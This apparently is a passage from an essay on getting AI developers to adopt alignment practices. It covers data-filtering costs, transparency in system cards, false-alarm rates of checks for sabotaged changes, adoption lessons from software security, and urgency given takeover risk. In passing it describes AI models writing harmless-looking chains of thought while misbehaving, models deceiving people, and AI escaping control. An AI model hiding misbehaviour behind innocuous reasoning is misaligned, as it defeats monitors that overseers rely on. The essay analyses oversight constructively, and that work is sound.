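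Screening training data keeps dangerous knowledge out of a model, though it doesn't make the model honest. Its overhead is the easiest to measure of any alignment practice. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), even the most thorough filter added less than 1% to the computing used for training, and a weaker one added 0.61%. For models that anyone can download, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) calls strict filtering the safeguard that has proved hardest to remove so far. It also estimates that further training could undo one such filter in a language model for less than $100.

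Davies and Bearman expect publishing results to take little extra work because developers already write system cards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has more than 25 pages on monitoring alone. But developers vary widely in how much openness they promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 of them from 0% to 77% on their commitments to share results. None had committed to letting outside testers report independently and without suppression.

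Candour can also hurt a developer. OpenAI attracted heavy criticism by reporting Astra's decline, while a company that hadn't measured it would have had nothing to report. Campaigners who attack every bad result may teach developers to test less. Common reporting rules would reduce this risk, because a developer couldn't avoid criticism just by staying silent.

### When a good check is mostly wrong

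A check that seems accurate can still be wrong most of the times it raises an alarm. Suppose a company makes 1,000 changes to its models and 20 of them are faulty. A check catches 90% of the faulty changes and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. It raises 18 true alarms and 98 false ones, so 84% of its alarms are false.

Google's limit of 10% would allow only two false alarms alongside the 18 true ones, assuming that developers act on every true one. If $p$ is the share of changes that are faulty and $c$ is the share of those that the check catches, the check can flag at most this share of sound changes:

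$$f = \frac{0.1}{0.9} \times \frac{cp}{1-p} = \frac{1}{9} \times \frac{0.9 \times 0.02}{0.98} \approx 0.002$$

That is about 0.2%, so the check would have to flag sound changes roughly fifty times less often.

The limit is this strict because faults are rare. If 200 of the 1,000 changes were faulty, the check could flag 2.5% of the sound ones. If none were faulty, every alarm would be false, however good the check. So the false alarms that Souly and colleagues found don't prove their grading model was poor, since there may have been no sabotage to detect.

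The company could send flagged changes through a second check of the same quality, and then a third. If the checks made their mistakes independently, about 15 true alarms and one false alarm would remain, which would meet the limit. But the company would miss more than a quarter of the faulty changes. Checks built on similar AI models would probably make similar mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller.

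Google's limit suits warnings that interrupt an engineer's work, but not every check needs to meet it. If specialists spent half an hour on each of the original 116 alarms, they would need 58 hours, or a little over three hours for each fault they found. That is well worth the time if the fault could make a widely used model deceive people. A company could therefore send noisy alarms to specialists, as Facebook does with Zoncolan, and interrupt everyone else only when an alarm is likely to be right.

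### Advice and how well the evidence supports it

The lesson with the strongest support is to have a central team make the fixes, because few of Google's developers objected to fixes written for them. An AI company's safety team could likewise convert old training code and write the tests itself before requiring other teams to use them. However, the evidence comes mainly from one unusually well-organised company, and nobody has a ready-made fix for most kinds of misalignment.

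Good evidence supports building a practice into the normal workflow, as Facebook did with Infer, and somewhat less supports simply making it the default. An AI company could turn on filtering and logging by default in its training software and let teams turn them off by recording a reason. The defaults have to be well chosen, because Microsoft's developers ranked having the wrong checks on by default as their biggest difficulty with static analysis.

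There is moderate evidence for starting with reversible pilots. The trial of Rust in the Linux kernel succeeded, and many experienced Rust users recommend starting small, but nobody compared a pilot with an immediate requirement. A monitor for AI agents could spend its first month only recording what it would have blocked. Engineers would see the false alarm rate before the monitor could stop their work, and they and the monitor's advocates could agree in advance what rate would end the trial. Pilots are less suited to changes in a model's basic design. Some of Astra's critics feared that even limited use of recurrent depth would set a precedent, and that other companies would then take it further.

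The evidence for relying on respected insiders is only suggestive, since it is mainly a correlation between seeing others use security tools and using them. Pachocki's case also shows that the advice has limits. He had publicly supported reporting how readable a model's reasoning is, and OpenAI did report it, but his support didn't prevent readability from declining.

The lesson that advocates should be honest about a practice's drawbacks has the weakest support, mostly from advocates describing what works for them. A co-author of the paper by Delaney and colleagues shows this honesty in *On keeping chains of thought monitorable*. The writer admits to being "pretty undecided", says the risk that the policies backfire seems real, and asks researchers to measure the tax and reduce it. Advocates should be this frank even without proof that it persuades anyone, because a developer who discovers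 a hidden drawback has good reason to distrust the next request.

UK AISI is now trying to persuade AI developers without compelling them. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it offers to help developers establish best practice that could later inform formal standards, and says it isn't seeking to mandate requirements. The paper came out in October, so it's too early to know whether companies will change their practices.

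### If there isn't time to be patient

Most of this advice takes time to follow, and there may be little time. A company that ships a buffer overflow can release a fix, but nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded it, or count on regaining control of an AI system once it is lost. The Rust trial in the kernel lasted about three years, and Paul Christiano sees a high risk of an AI takeover within that time. If he is right, offending some engineers matters very little compared with getting safeguards in place sooner.

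Advocates can push for fast change without being zealous. Public shaming probably encourages pretence when the work is hard to check, as much alignment work is. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, worries about this kind of pretence. Its *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) declines to recommend that companies publish their models' internal reasoning, because outside pressure might lead companies to clean it up. It also advises against training reasoning to "look nice", since a model could then write harmless-looking thoughts and still misbehave. Advocates should therefore ask for fixed deadlines, access for outside testers and rules that bind every competitor. Project Zero got faster fixes by setting a deadline and credibly threatening to publish, without insulting anyone.

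This reply fails when nobody is both able and willing to set a deadline. Advocates may then have only public pressure. They can also point out that no experiment has shown that zeal reduces adoption among engineers, and that extreme campaigners sometimes make moderate ones look more reasonable.

How much time is left also matters. Suppose a patient approach gets 30% of companies using a practice in the first year, 60% in the second and 90% in the third, while an angry campaign gets 50% in the first year and stays there. The campaign provides more total protection over one year and slightly more over two, but the patient approach provides more over three. Nobody knows the real percentages, so people who agree about how programmers react can still disagree about what to do.

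Some practices are also more urgent than others. Developers have to screen training data before they train a model, and models' readable reasoning may become less informative while developers debate how to preserve it. Advocates also have a good case for pressing hard now for published results and outside access, which require relatively little of engineers. A new monitor that could block engineers' work can still go through a month's trial.
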